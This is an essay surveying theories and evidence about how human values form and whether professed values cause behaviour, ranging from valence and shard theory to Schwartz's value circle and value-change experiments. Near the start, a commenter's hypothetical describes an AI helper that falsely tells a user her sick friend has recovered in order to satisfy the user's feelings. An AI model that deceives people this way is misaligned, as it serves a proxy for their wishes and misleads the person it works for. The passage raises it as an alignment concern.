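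The theory doesn't explain why Ruth would value honesty over deceit. Suppose one of her control systems predicts that she will tell the truth. Lying then produces an error, and she feels bad. But if the system predicted that she would deceive people, telling the truth would produce the error, and the same theory would describe a committed liar. One commenter objected more generally that anybody can describe any set of values as minimising prediction error by choosing suitable predictions, so the description doesn't help to work out what the values are. Worley had said that most of the set points were probably fixed and useful for survival. That explains why Ruth doesn't sit in a dark room to avoid all surprise, since she would soon get hungry, which is a departure from a set point. But the explanation then depends mostly on the set points, which the theory doesn't list.

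*Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), by Beren Millidge, who has worked on predictive theories of the brain, responds to Ratoff's argument that people's goals take the form of prediction errors to be minimised and that advanced AI would probably work the same way. Millidge replied that the danger comes from agents that can have arbitrary goals, because almost all such goals are unfriendly to people. He thought an agent that only imitates the average human would be safe but would add little, since there are already plenty of average humans.

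Even if the brain does compute a single rating, Charlie Steiner's objection that this isn't what people mean by their values still applies. Another commenter pointed out that an AI can't help people if it only has preferences about their brain states, because it also needs to know what in the world those states refer to. Suppose Ruth wants her friend Asha to recover from an illness. A helper that cared only about Ruth's valence could tell her that Asha had recovered instead of helping Asha recover.

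Worley agreed that some ways of reducing values to valence would leave out much of what people care about. But he argued that a brain must compute those other concerns too, so they also appear as valence. He didn't think neuroscience was enough by itself, and he admitted that valence alone doesn't fully explain people's wishes about their own preferences, or their more idealised values. His reply establishes that Ruth's concern for Asha depends on her brain, but not that the concern can be read from a rating, since a rating can depend on a concern without showing what the concern is about.

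### A rating attached to a thought

In Steven Byrnes's account, the rating, or valence, belongs to a thought, such as an idea or a plan, and the thought supplies the content that a number alone lacks. Byrnes studies the brain to understand how AI built on similar principles might behave. The introduction to his valence series describes valence as a central ingredient of the brain's model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner uses a model of the world as well as rewards. He uses the word to mean something closer to motivation than to pleasure, so Ruth can feel drawn to check her phone without enjoying it.

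If a thought has positive valence, Ruth keeps it in mind, and if it is a plan, she tends to carry it out. If its valence is negative, she tends to drop it and think of something else. Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as roughly the sum of the valences of the concepts in it. Suppose that, for Ruth, "seeing Asha" has a valence of +4, "rain" −2 and "a long bus ride" −1. The thought of visiting Asha by bus in the rain then has a valence of +1, so she goes. If the valence of the bus ride fell below −2, the total would be negative and she would stay at home.

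A reader of the series saw no reason why the concepts' values should add up like this, and suggested that the brain might learn some other function. This is a good objection. If "Asha" is worth +4 and "hospital" −5, adding them gives −1 for the news that Asha is home from hospital, though Ruth would be delighted to hear it. The brain's valuation must depend on how the concepts are related as well as which ones are present.

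Byrnes thinks he came to value integrity because some social drives, together with the situations he had been in, led him to see acting with integrity as a good idea. He then kept valuing it as more than a means to an end. Even when he is certain that nobody would catch him, he still feels some motivation to act with integrity, though not always enough to do so. On this account, the concept of honesty first becomes linked to approval, and that link later gives the concept its own valence.

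Because valence belongs to thoughts, Ruth can like the thought of being honest and dislike the thought of a particular honest act. Byrnes uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which someone likes thinking about studying Swahili but dislikes studying it, and so keeps intending to study but never does. Byrnes suspects that people's wishes about their own desires come disproportionately from the drive for social status, while their ordinary desires come from hundreds of sources, including hunger and laziness. This would explain why the wishes look simpler and more consistent than the desires. If he is right, moving to a town where people admire frankness less should weaken Ruth's wish to be frank faster than it weakens an ordinary desire, such as her taste for soup, though Byrnes doesn't propose this test.

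In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes calls valence the material from which everything normative is made, meaning all desires, preferences and values. He compares this to saying that something is made of atoms, which leaves most of it still to be understood. The main gap is the innate drives, which he treats mostly as a single category in his series, although he thinks they are varied and worth studying in detail. Until someone describes them, the account can't predict which concepts will gain a positive valence in a given childhood.

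### From a juice pouch to a value

In 2022, the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner tried to describe that learning process. Their shard theory defines a value as an influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. They accept that this definition is broad enough to include a weakness for doughnuts.

The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain:

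- Most of the local wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is close to random at first, although genes may fix its large-scale layout.
- The brain learns by predicting what it will perceive and think next, and correcting itself when it is wrong. In this way it builds a model of the world.
- Genetically specified circuits deep in the brain detect certain simple events and produce reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and routines led to it.

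Pope and Turner infer that genes can't directly make people care about an idea they have to learn. A child learns the concept of death from experience, and the concept won't form in the same place in every brain, so no inherited circuit could connect to it and produce fear. Genes can specify a response to sugar on the tongue much more easily.

Pope and Turner's main example starts with a hungry baby who happens to drink from a juice pouch. A circuit that detects sugar produces reward, which strengthens the routine she has just used, grabbing a pouch when it is in front of her. At first she can't look for juice that is out of sight. Later, once she has a simple model of the room, she turns round, sees a pouch behind her and drinks. The reward now strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her, as well as grabbing it. Over many repetitions she learns longer sequences,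 and eventually she can plan. Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of influences a shard, in this case the juice shard.

When several shards are active, each makes some plans more likely and others less likely. Pope and Turner call this bidding, though they think most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Bidding resembles an existing description of how the lamprey, a primitive fish, chooses what to do. Different regions of its brain support behaviours such as tracking prey and fleeing, and the striatum lets the strongest signal control the muscles. This resemblance makes competition between influences more biologically plausible, but it doesn't show that human values consist of such influences, or that reward builds them.

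Shard theory explains why the child comes to value juice as well as the reward. The reward strengthened the routines that led to it, and those routines involved her concept of a juice pouch. She had no concept of her own sugar-detecting circuit, so she had no routine aimed at activating it that could be strengthened. If someone offers years later to stimulate the circuit with a wire, she can foresee that she would drink less juice afterwards, and her juice shard counts against the plan. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that people constantly exploit their own reward systems with social media and video games, and that a theory on which they avoid doing so would be wrong about most of modern life. A defender answered that the theory is about why people refuse the wire even though they know how rewarding it would be. The theory has to explain both behaviours, and so far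 it explains the refusal better than the video games.

David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), extends the idea to conflicts between values. For example, someone turns down a place at a prestigious law school because she dislikes her own egotism and expects a legal career to make it worse. Her choice would be puzzling if she had one fixed set of aims, because the money she earned would help her achieve them. On Udell's account, her other shards are strong enough to block the plan now, and she can foresee that they would be too weak to do so later.

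Udell uses the same idea to explain moral principles, and this suggests how honesty could arise. Suppose Ruth has learned separately not to lie to Asha, not to cheat at cards and not to deceive her employer. If these influences have to share control of her behaviour, the policy "be honest" satisfies them all in the settings where each applies. Outside those settings, nothing she has learned determines what the policy should require. This fits the common experience of being confident in a principle until somebody describes a strange case.

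### What shard theory leaves out

Pope and Turner acknowledge several gaps in their account. Feeling embarrassed the day after sending a drunken text seems to make people less likely to do it again, but no inherited circuit could recognise a text message, and Pope and Turner don't know how the brain computes the penalty. Their account also leaves out much of what people learn by imitation and from their culture, which must matter a great deal for honesty. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce jealousy at seeing a partner dance with someone else, Turner said he didn't know but offered some speculation.

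Udell thinks the largest gap in shard theory is its failure to explain how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they get older. Someone may realise at forty that something they did at twenty was unkind, and change without any new punishment. In shard theory, the reward circuits respond only to simple signals, so they can't use this improved understanding. Udell says problems like this might well refute the theory, and he thinks its attempt to explain learned values will probably fail.

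Pope and Turner use an invented claim, that tall sunflowers make people timid, to illustrate the limits of what the theory can explain. Most people would never have been rewarded for being timid near sunflowers, so the theory implies that the claim is false. But most of their examples explain behaviour that was already well known, and one can usually find some past reward that fits. One alignment researcher thought that most of the theory's true claims had already appeared in work on predictive processing and on minds made of several agents, and that its new claims were mostly confused.

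A reader suggested a firmer prediction about the marshmallow experiment, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Children whose parents reliably kept promises should be more willing to wait, because acting on a promise has brought them rewards before. This prediction is falsifiable, but a child who simply calculates that reliable adults are worth waiting for would behave the same way.

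### Heritable values

In October 2022 Miller published a longer critique, arguing that shard theory understates the role of genes. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have essentially the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genetic differences that siblings can have. Suppose scores on a scale of political attitudes have a correlation of 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. A simple method doubles the difference, which gives a heritability of 0.40. The method assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' environments in ways that affect their attitudes.

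Miller cites a heritability of about 40% for both political values and the five broad personality traits that psychologists measure most often. Moral and religious attitudes are heritable too. A 2015 review of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 49%. Growing up in the same family typically made little difference. Heritability describes the differences between people, so a figure of 40% doesn't mean that genes produce 40% of Ruth's politics. The figure could also change if people's circumstances did.

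Turner accepted that values are heritable but denied that this shows genes encode them. Mathematical ability is also heritable, and he thought it unlikely that evolution had built mathematics into the brain. Genes might instead affect how quickly some brain regions learn, or how their neurons connect at first. Similarly, changing an artificial network's starting connections can affect how well it learns without giving it any particular knowledge. Another defender of this view suggested that small children differ in attention and in how they handle emotion, and then form different values around their different experiences.

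Miller also argued that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth. The heritability of intelligence instead rises, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. But shard theory doesn't clearly imply a fall. If one child finds company slightly more rewarding than another child does, she may seek out more of it, get better at socialising and find company more rewarding still, so a small genetic difference grows. Twin studies have also found that the heritability of personality, unlike that of intelligence, falls over the lifespan.

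Miller also objected to the claim that genes can't connect to learned concepts. Genes build hearts and eyes without a finished organ to copy, so he saw no reason why they couldn't build values. This misses part of Pope and Turner's argument, which is that genes can't specify a connection to something whose location isn't fixed. A heart develops in much the same place in everybody, but the concept of honesty depends on what a person has heard and seen. Miller has a stronger objection, based on studies that found genetic influences on connections and tissue structure throughout the cortex. Pope and Turner can reply that they allow genes to shape the large-scale layout, but their first assumption becomes weaker the more detailed those influences turn out to be.

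Turner's reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because some adjustment to learning could account for almost any heritable value. The reply would be more informative if it led to a specific prediction. For example, if certain genes make approval more rewarding, people who carry them should become more devout than their neighbours in a devout village, and more sceptical than their neighbours in a town that admires scepticism. If the genes encoded devotion directly, they should favour it in both places.

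### Values as concepts

In 2023, Millidge argued instead that human values are largely linguistic concepts. In his account, the cortex learns a compact model of the world, mostly by prediction, in which similar ideas have similar representations. The basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures that includes the striatum, learn from reward which of these representations to pursue. A system that learned only from raw sights and tastes could come to want sugar, but learning from the cortex's representations makes it possible to want justice, because justice is one of the inputs that reward can act on.

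This explains honesty more simply than shard theory does. Ruth can learn the concept from stories and conversation, along with its links to trust, loyalty and shame. A little approval for one honest act may then make her value other honest acts that she has never tried, so she doesn't need hundreds of separate rewards to build up the value. If so, people whose languages divide up honesty differently should value somewhat different things. Millidge also thinks that people's built-in rewards leave their adult aims very open, so culture can do a lot to shape them.

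Byrnes doubted that words in particular were so important. Some words have two meanings, and people can easily value one and not the other. Some people find it hard to put their values into words, and some have much less of an inner monologue than others. Millidge agreed about words themselves. He used "linguistic" to mean abstract representations in the cortex, which he thinks language shapes and mostly matches. That makes his claim more plausible but less distinctive, because Byrnes also thinks people attach valence to learned concepts.

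Byrnes and Millidge disagree about social rewards. Byrnes thinks innate drives make impressing one's friends rewarding, just as they make eating rewarding when one is hungry. Millidge agrees that gaining status is rewarding in itself, but he thinks people pursue it largely through learned ideas about what deserves admiration. Neither account explains in detail how the brain detects admiration, so both lack a critical link between neurons and that concept.

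### Rules that pay in many settings

*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) offers the most explicit model of how a person might come to adopt an abstract value. The model has three levels. Basic values are experiences that are good or bad without any learning, such as food, pain, social esteem or the sight of someone else in pain. Contextual values are actions or things that lead to basic values in a particular setting. Ultimate values are rules or aims that do well across many settings, and Rigoli's examples include "be honest" and "cultivate friendship".

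He proposes that the brain chooses an ultimate value by a kind of backward inference. It takes reward as given and works out which aim would most probably have led to it:

P(aim | reward) ∝ P(aim) × P(reward | aim)

The last term is an average over the settings the person expects to meet in life. P(aim) is how attractive the aim was to begin with. The person adopts the aim with the highest result and then pursues it everywhere, even in settings where another aim would bring more reward.

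Suppose Ruth is choosing between friendship and money as her main aim in life. She finds them equally attractive at first and expects to spend equal time in three settings. The figures below are invented.

| Setting | Chance of reward if she puts friendship first | Chance of reward if she puts money first |
|---|---|---|
| At work | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| At weekends | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| When she is ill | 0.9 | 0.1 |
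| Average | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The probability for friendship is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 64%, so Ruth adopts friendship. She then puts friends first at work too, although money would serve her better there. Rigoli thinks this inference happens without awareness. Ruth finds that friendship matters to her, and she no longer pursues it for the rewards that led her to adopt it. Psychologists have seen something similar in animals, which will work for tokens associated with food even when the work never brings food.

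Such a rule makes choices easier. Someone who follows "do not lie" doesn't have to work out in every conversation whether a lie would benefit her. If honesty usually serves her well, the effort she saves may outweigh what she loses when a lie would have served her better.

The model predicts effort and mood separately. Rigoli suggests that people pursue an aim more vigorously when it is clearly better than the alternatives, and feel happier when it brings more basic rewards. Someone who believes that only a life of suffering can save her from hell may therefore pursue suffering vigorously and be miserable. Ruth should be fairly cheerful, because she expects friendship to be rewarding 70% of the time, but she should pursue it less vigorously than someone whose probabilities were 95% and 5%.

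The model's results depend heavily on P(aim). In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury, and gives them probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. With the chances of reward that Rigoli lists, three equally common settings and no initial leaning, the probabilities would be 50%, 25% and 25%. Changing how common each setting is cannot bring philosophy down to 10%, so Alexander must have been less drawn to it from the start. Rigoli mentions experience and social influence as sources of such beliefs, but leaves the details of learning for later work. He also treats all basic values as either reward or punishment. The model is a proposal about what the brain computes, and Rigoli doesn't identify the neurons or brain regions that carry out the inference.

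### Friendship in two accounts

Byrnes, Rigoli, and Pope and Turner all describe people pursuing something first because it leads to reward and later for itself. They differ on when the resulting value should affect behaviour, as Ruth's friendship with Asha illustrates.

In shard theory, Ruth's friendship with Asha might begin with a circuit that responds to smiles. Ruth tells a joke over lunch, Asha smiles, and the resulting reward strengthens whatever led to it. Ruth becomes more likely to joke with Asha, then to sit beside her, and then, once she can predict where Asha will be, to make plans to meet her. These tendencies are strongest in situations like those where she learned them. Turner says he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. Ruth should likewise be keener to arrange next week's lunch during this week's than when she is alone, and more willing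 to help Asha if Asha asks in person.

In Rigoli's model, friendship begins with similar rewards, but Ruth works out that it is rewarding in many settings and adopts it as a general aim. She should then act on it whether or not Asha is in the room. The model also allows for temptation, because a strong cue can make one setting dominate her thinking and let a different aim win for a while. If the sight of her office makes work count for 90% of her estimate and the other two settings for 5% each, the average for money rises to 0.74, the average for friendship falls to about 0.45, and she stays late instead of meeting Asha.

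Pope and Turner's account and Rigoli's both allow the situation to matter, so showing that it does won't decide between them. A researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *To Make Better Choices, Understand How Your Brain Processes Values* reports that people are more motivated by rewards that involve somebody who feels close to them, and that imagining a distant reward in concrete terms makes it feel closer. For example, people may give more to UNICEF if they imagine what the money would do for one child. Pope and Turner could say that imagining the child activates influences learned from dealing with real children, while Rigoli could say that the imagined child works as a cue.

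A better test would separate what Ruth has experienced from what she expects. Suppose Asha moves abroad, and they begin to talk through an unfamiliar app. Ruth has good reason to believe that helping Asha this way will be as rewarding as it was in person, perhaps because mutual friends have told her so. Helping takes the same effort, and nothing nearby tempts her to do something else. In Rigoli's model, her expectations determine how much friendship counts, so she should help as readily as before. Shard theory gives more weight to past rewards, and she has had none in this setting, so she should help less at first, then more as the conversations become rewarding.

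A researcher would need many pairs of friends and would have to check that their expectations were equal. Shard theory would also need a way to determine in advance how similar two situations are to a person's brain. If Ruth's friendship shard responds to the thought "Asha needs help", an unfamiliar app may hardly change the context, and Pope and Turner could then explain either result. They could avoid this by first measuring the similarity, for instance by comparing Ruth's brain activity when Asha asks for help in person and through the app, and then predicting how far her willingness to help should fall.

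## Do the values people profess change what they do?

Shard theory and Rigoli's model both assume that valuing friendship changes how Ruth behaves. Psychologists who study personal values have tried to check this by asking people what they care about and comparing their answers with what they do. Most of them use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes values as mental representations of goals that people need to survive. People have to meet their bodily needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going. Since everybody faces these requirements, Schwartz expects people in any culture to recognise the resulting values.

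### The questionnaire and the circle

Schwartz's oldest questionnaire lists 57 abstract terms, such as "equality" and "wealth". People rate each one from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). This assumes that they have put their values into words and can report them accurately. In his later questionnaires, people read descriptions of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important never to annoy anyone, and say how similar they are to that person, so they only have to recognise their values in somebody else.

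Researchers usually compare each rating with the person's own average. If Ruth gives benevolence a 5 and her ratings average 4, her score is +1. A colleague who also gives it a 5 but averages 5.5 gets −0.5. Schwartz prefers these relative scores for most purposes because behaviour usually involves giving up some of one value for another.

He sorts the ten values into four groups, each of which conflicts with one of the others:

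| Group | Values | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people one knows) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

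The arrangement comes from correlations across people. Suppose people who score high on benevolence tend to score high on universalism (a correlation of 0.3) and low on power (−0.5). A computer program draws each value as a point on a page, placing values closer together the more positively they correlate. Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky first did this with an older survey by Milton Rokeach, in which people ranked 18 goals in life and 18 ways of behaving. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts that the values formed a circle. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they find useful, and his newest questionnaire divides it into 19 values.

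The circle is clearer in some samples than in others. The oldest questionnaire separated all ten values in 30% of 49 samples, and the newest did so in 80% of 90. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* reports that 12 of the 19 values fell in the predicted order. Hedonism and stimulation were swapped, and some kinds of benevolence had moved past universalism. The program started from the predicted circle and adjusted it to fit the data, which may have made the match look better than a random start would have.

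Even an imperfect circle is useful for prediction. Religious people tend to score highest on tradition, and the correlation between religiosity and the other values usually falls in both directions around the circle and is lowest at hedonism. If Ruth's colleagues who score higher on universalism give more to flood relief, we can guess that those who score high on power give less.

Schwartz explains the circle by conflict between values, because pursuing one can get in the way of pursuing another. But other causal explanations would also fit the correlations. A strict upbringing might strengthen both tradition and conformity without either affecting the other. The meanings of the words may also contribute, because people produce a broadly similar arrangement when they judge only how similar the values are, not how much they care about them. Some of the negative correlations come from the scoring.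 Relative scores have to add up to zero, so ten unrelated ratings that vary equally would correlate at about −0.11 with one another once converted to relative scores. This affects every pair alike, so it can't create a circle, but it means that a slightly negative correlation isn't evidence of conflict.

So far, the circle is a descriptive model. It summarises how people differ, but doesn't establish what would happen to Ruth's interest in power if somebody made her more benevolent.

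### Is a score a cause or a summary?

Suppose Ruth gets a high score for benevolence. We might say that she answered as she did because she is benevolent. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden examine the assumptions behind statements like this. A latent variable, such as intelligence or dominance, is something researchers infer from a set of answers rather than observe directly.

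Borsboom and colleagues contrast two models. In the first, a latent variable causes people's answers. Dominance, for example, makes people more inclined to agree that they would make good military leaders. In the second, a variable such as socioeconomic status summarises the measurements. It may combine income, education and neighbourhood, so a person's status rises because she gets a pay rise, not the other way round. If benevolence is like dominance, something in Ruth leads her to give kind answers. If it is like socioeconomic status, "benevolent" is a label for separate habits and opinions, each with its own cause.

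A good statistical fit doesn't show whether a model of values is causal or only descriptive. In one demonstration, people tossed several coins and an analyst treated the results as answers to a test. The results fit a standard model of test-taking perfectly, even though the tosses didn't depend on any ability.

Even if the first model is correct, it may describe only differences between people. Suppose 70% of people with Ruth's score say they would visit a sick neighbour. Each of them might say so 70% of the time, or 70% of them might always say so and the rest never. A questionnaire that everybody fills in once gives the same result in both cases, although in the second case no individual's answer involves chance.

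Borsboom and colleagues compare intelligence with height. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as replacing him with a taller man would, so a difference in height between two people has the same effect as a change in one person's height. Nobody has shown this for intelligence, so "Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent" may only be a comparison between him and somebody else. In simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, each person's answers varied over time according to a different model, yet a simple model of the differences between people could still fit the group.

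Ruth's values could also change in ways the circle doesn't predict. Across people, those who value achievement more tend to value benevolence less. But if Ruth became head of a nursing team, she might start to care more about both success and her colleagues.

Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can't cause differences between people unless it also acts within them. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with making clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are. Weinberger's view fits better with the interventionist account of causation. If benevolence causes some people to give more than others, then making at least some of them more or less benevolent should change how much they give, and replacing one person with a kinder one doesn't test that.

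Researchers have fitted the circle to individual people's ratings in samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, and it represented most people well. This is evidence that the priorities Ruth reports on the form follow the circle's pattern, but not that changing one would change the others.

### How well do values predict behaviour?

Correlations between values and behaviour are "usually weak to moderate", according to *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022). Psychologists often use those words for correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, someone in the top half for a value has roughly a 60% chance of being in the top half for the behaviour. At 0.1, the chance is 53%, and if the two were unrelated it would be 50%.

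Some of this weakness comes from the questionnaires. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.57 for the 21-question version, where 1 would mean that the questions for each value agreed perfectly. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.3, even if researchers measured the behaviour without error.

The strength of the relation between values and behaviour also depends on the value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong relations for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. They suggested that social norms might explain the difference. If nearly everyone in an office signs a colleague's birthday card, signing it is weak evidence of benevolence. On this explanation, a value could cause behaviour and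 still correlate weakly with it, because norms produce the same behaviour in people who lack the value.

Lee and colleagues found that the correlations between values and behaviour were stronger among people who considered a value more important, even for behaviour with tight practical limits, such as the share of spending that went on clothes and shoes. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern one and two years later in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. It also found the pattern when comparing people's scores for tradition and universalism with their charitable donations.

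Most of this research relies on people's reports of their own behaviour. Someone who likes to think of herself as kind may rate benevolence highly and also remember more of her good deeds. *Linking self-transcendence values to classroom prosocial behavior* (2025) avoided this problem by asking teachers how helpful their pupils were. Among 395 children, those who held self-transcendence values more strongly in fourth grade became more helpful during fifth grade. The children's sense that their teachers supported their independence mediated this link, which the researchers took as a sign that pupils help to shape their own surroundings.

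Because these studies measured values before behaviour, the later behaviour can't have produced the earlier score, but something else could have caused both. A family that belongs to a church may teach a child to value tradition and also take her to collections every Christmas. Genes that influence values may also influence behaviour by other routes.

Values on opposite sides of the circle are also less opposed in behaviour than their positions suggest. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* gives a strict version of the theory, in which a single act can serve neighbouring values but not opposing ones. Ruth's donations in front of an observer seem to be a counterexample, since they help flood victims and also improve her standing. In data from 176,216 people in 78 countries, *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024)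 found that self-focused values and traits tended to go with both helpful and harmful behaviour, though the link with helpfulness varied a lot between countries. Other-focused values and traits generally went with more helping and less harm.

If values affect behaviour, they may do so by making some options more attractive. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people read about situations with two possible actions, each expressing a different value. Their values predicted which action they chose, but not once the researchers controlled for how attractive each action seemed. We should expect this result if benevolence works by raising the subjective value of helping, but also if "benevolence" merely summarises which actions a person finds attractive.

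### Trying to change a value

To separate these explanations, researchers have to change a value and see whether behaviour changes. Ordinary life also changes people's values, and *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that when one value rises, compatible values tend to rise too and conflicting ones may fall. But a divorce or a new job also changes a person's income, social circle and free time, any of which could affect behaviour directly.

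By the early 1970s, Rokeach had found a way to change people's professed values in the laboratory. He showed American students that their fellow students ranked freedom well above equality, and suggested that such people cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Many of the students raised their ranking of equality. Months later, the students who had been shown the rankings were more likely than a control group to respond to a letter from a civil rights organisation seeking members.

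In 2009 Gregory Maio and colleagues adapted this kind of confrontation to test the circle. In their first experiment, they changed how much importance students gave to one set of social values. Compatible values became more important, opposing values became less important, and values at right angles to the original set on the circle didn't change. Forcing the scores to add up to zero can't explain the whole pattern, because that would push compatible values down too.

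Their other four experiments used priming, which means bringing a value to mind without arguing for it. Priming security made people tidier and less curious, while priming self-direction did the opposite. In the last experiment, people primed with achievement did better at puzzles and helped the experimenter less, while people primed with benevolence did worse and helped more. These results are striking because they link opposite sides of the circle to opposite changes in behaviour. But the effects were temporary and may not reflect any change in people's lasting priorities, and larger repeats of other priming experiments from that period have often failed to reproduce the original results.

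Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv aimed for a more lasting change in 2014. Their 30-minute programme encouraged students to persuade themselves that helping others matters, using several exercises. A control group did comparable exercises about whether personality can change. The three experiments had 142 participants in total:

- In the first, the programme raised the importance that American students gave to benevolence.
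- In the second, it did the same in Israel and made students more willing to volunteer.
- In the third, the increase in benevolence lasted at least four weeks.

The four-week result was for the ratings, though, and volunteering was measured in a different experiment, only as a stated willingness. The experiments don't show whether the students would still have volunteered a month later, or whether they would have turned up. The experiments also averaged fewer than 50 people each, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

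A bigger difficulty is that researchers randomly assigned the programme, not the value. Half an hour of thinking about kindness may put students in a better mood, remind them that others expect them to help, or make them guess what the experimenters hope to see. Any of these could increase both benevolence and volunteering without the first causing the second. Rokeach's method makes social expectations especially likely to matter, because it tells students what their peers think. Arieli and colleagues gave no false feedback or information about norms, so these can't explain their result. Nor can effort alone, because their control group did a similar amount of work. But the control exercises weren't about helping, so they didn't hint that volunteering was the desired answer, as the programme may have.

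Showing that students whose benevolence rose more also volunteered more wouldn't solve the problem, because students who took the exercises more seriously might change more in both, even if neither change caused the other. Suppose the programme raises volunteering from 40% to 60%, and a funny film lifts students' mood as much as the programme does without affecting their benevolence. If volunteering rises to 58% after the film, mood probably explains most of the programme's effect, and if it stays near 40%, mood probably explains little. Researchers would need similar comparisons for norms and expectations. The evidence would be stronger still if several unrelated ways of raising benevolence all increased helping in proportion to how much they raised it, since they would be unlikely to share the same side effects.

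The experiments are stronger evidence than the correlations that professed values help cause behaviour. They also support Schwartz's circle as a causal claim in one respect, because changing some values changed others in the predicted directions. They don't establish that each of his ten scores corresponds to a separate cause inside the person.

### Values that people refuse to sell

Brain imaging might show where in the brain such causes are. In 2012 Tobias Brosch and colleagues scanned people as they judged what objects were worth and how important they found actions that express personal values. Judging objects engaged the inner part of the OFC, as in earlier work. Judging actions engaged the medial prefrontal cortex, which is also active when people think about themselves, and the dorsal striatum, which helps to select actions. This suggests that asking Ruth how much she values honesty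 is at least partly a different question from asking how many lunches it is worth to her.

Gregory Berns and colleagues studied sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money. They scanned the brains of 32 American adults as they considered 62 pairs of opposing statements, on topics from tea-drinking to abortion, and chose one from each pair. Participants could then auction their choices for up to $100 each, signing a document that asserted the opposite of any choice they sold, or keep a choice out of the auction.

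Statements that people later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, nearer the front. Earlier studies had linked these regions to judging right and wrong and to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that sacred values work through rules such as "I don't lie about this" rather than by weighing pros and cons. If so, the brain doesn't put everything Ruth cares about on a common scale when she chooses.

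Activity in these two regions is weak evidence that people are following rules, because both regions are active in many other tasks. The left temporoparietal junction, for instance, also responds when people think about what others believe. The auction also can't distinguish someone who follows a rule from someone who wants more money, since a person who refuses $100 to deny her religion might accept $5,000.

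The scans add to the behavioral evidence by showing that the brain responded differently to these statements before anyone offered to buy them, so the difference wasn't just a reaction to the insult of the offer. But a correlation between activity in a region and a refusal to sell doesn't show that the region contributes to the refusal. The juice experiments had much the same limitation before researchers applied electrical current. Researchers could temporarily disrupt the prefrontal region with a magnetic pulse. If people then sold statements they would otherwise have kept, but still bargained just as hard over tea and coffee, that would be evidence that the region helps sacred values govern choices.

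### Values outside the person

The psychologist Bert Hodges and his colleagues argue that all of this research is wrong to look for values in people. On their ecological view, values are requirements that an activity has to meet to go well, and they belong to the relations among people, tools and surroundings. Gordon College's *Values* uses the example of driving, which has to be accurate, safe, efficient and considerate. These requirements conflict, and none of them ranks permanently above the others, so safety may matter most at a junction and speed on an open road.

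Researchers had found that drivers judging when another vehicle would arrive acted "too soon". This is an error if accuracy is the only standard, but Hodges thinks the drivers are also meeting the demands of safety, since stopping early is nearly always better than stopping late. This after-the-fact explanation is too easy, because one can justify almost any gap a driver leaves by appealing to enough values.

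A more severe test of the ecological view is to ask what should change the gap. Older drivers leave more room, and a researcher using Schwartz's questionnaire might look for a stronger concern with security. On the ecological view, older drivers need a larger gap to meet the same requirements because their eyesight and reflexes have worsened. Fitting their cars with reliable automatic brakes should then shrink the gap, even if their questionnaire answers stay the same. A theorist who locates values in the driver could accept that result too, by saying that the brakes changed what a cautious person needs to do. The two views differ more clearly in what they predict about rankings. If values are stable priorities, drivers who put safety first in one setting should tend to do so in others, whereas if the road determines their priorities, knowing the road should help us predict those priorities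 much more than knowing the driver. Schwartz partly allows for this, accepting that people's priorities in particular situations may vary around their general ones.

Hodges and colleagues also tested how people answer when they can't see a display properly but have heard correct answers from others who can. Anyone who wanted only to be right should have repeated those answers. Hodges predicted that people would sometimes give a different, wrong answer, because an honest speaker wouldn't claim to have seen what she hasn't. Some people did so in a 2014 series of experiments. We couldn't have predicted from a participant's high honesty score whether she would repeat the right answer or make up a wrong one, because the honest answer depends on where she is sitting and what the others take her to be reporting.

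## Can a value be a cause if neurons do all the work?

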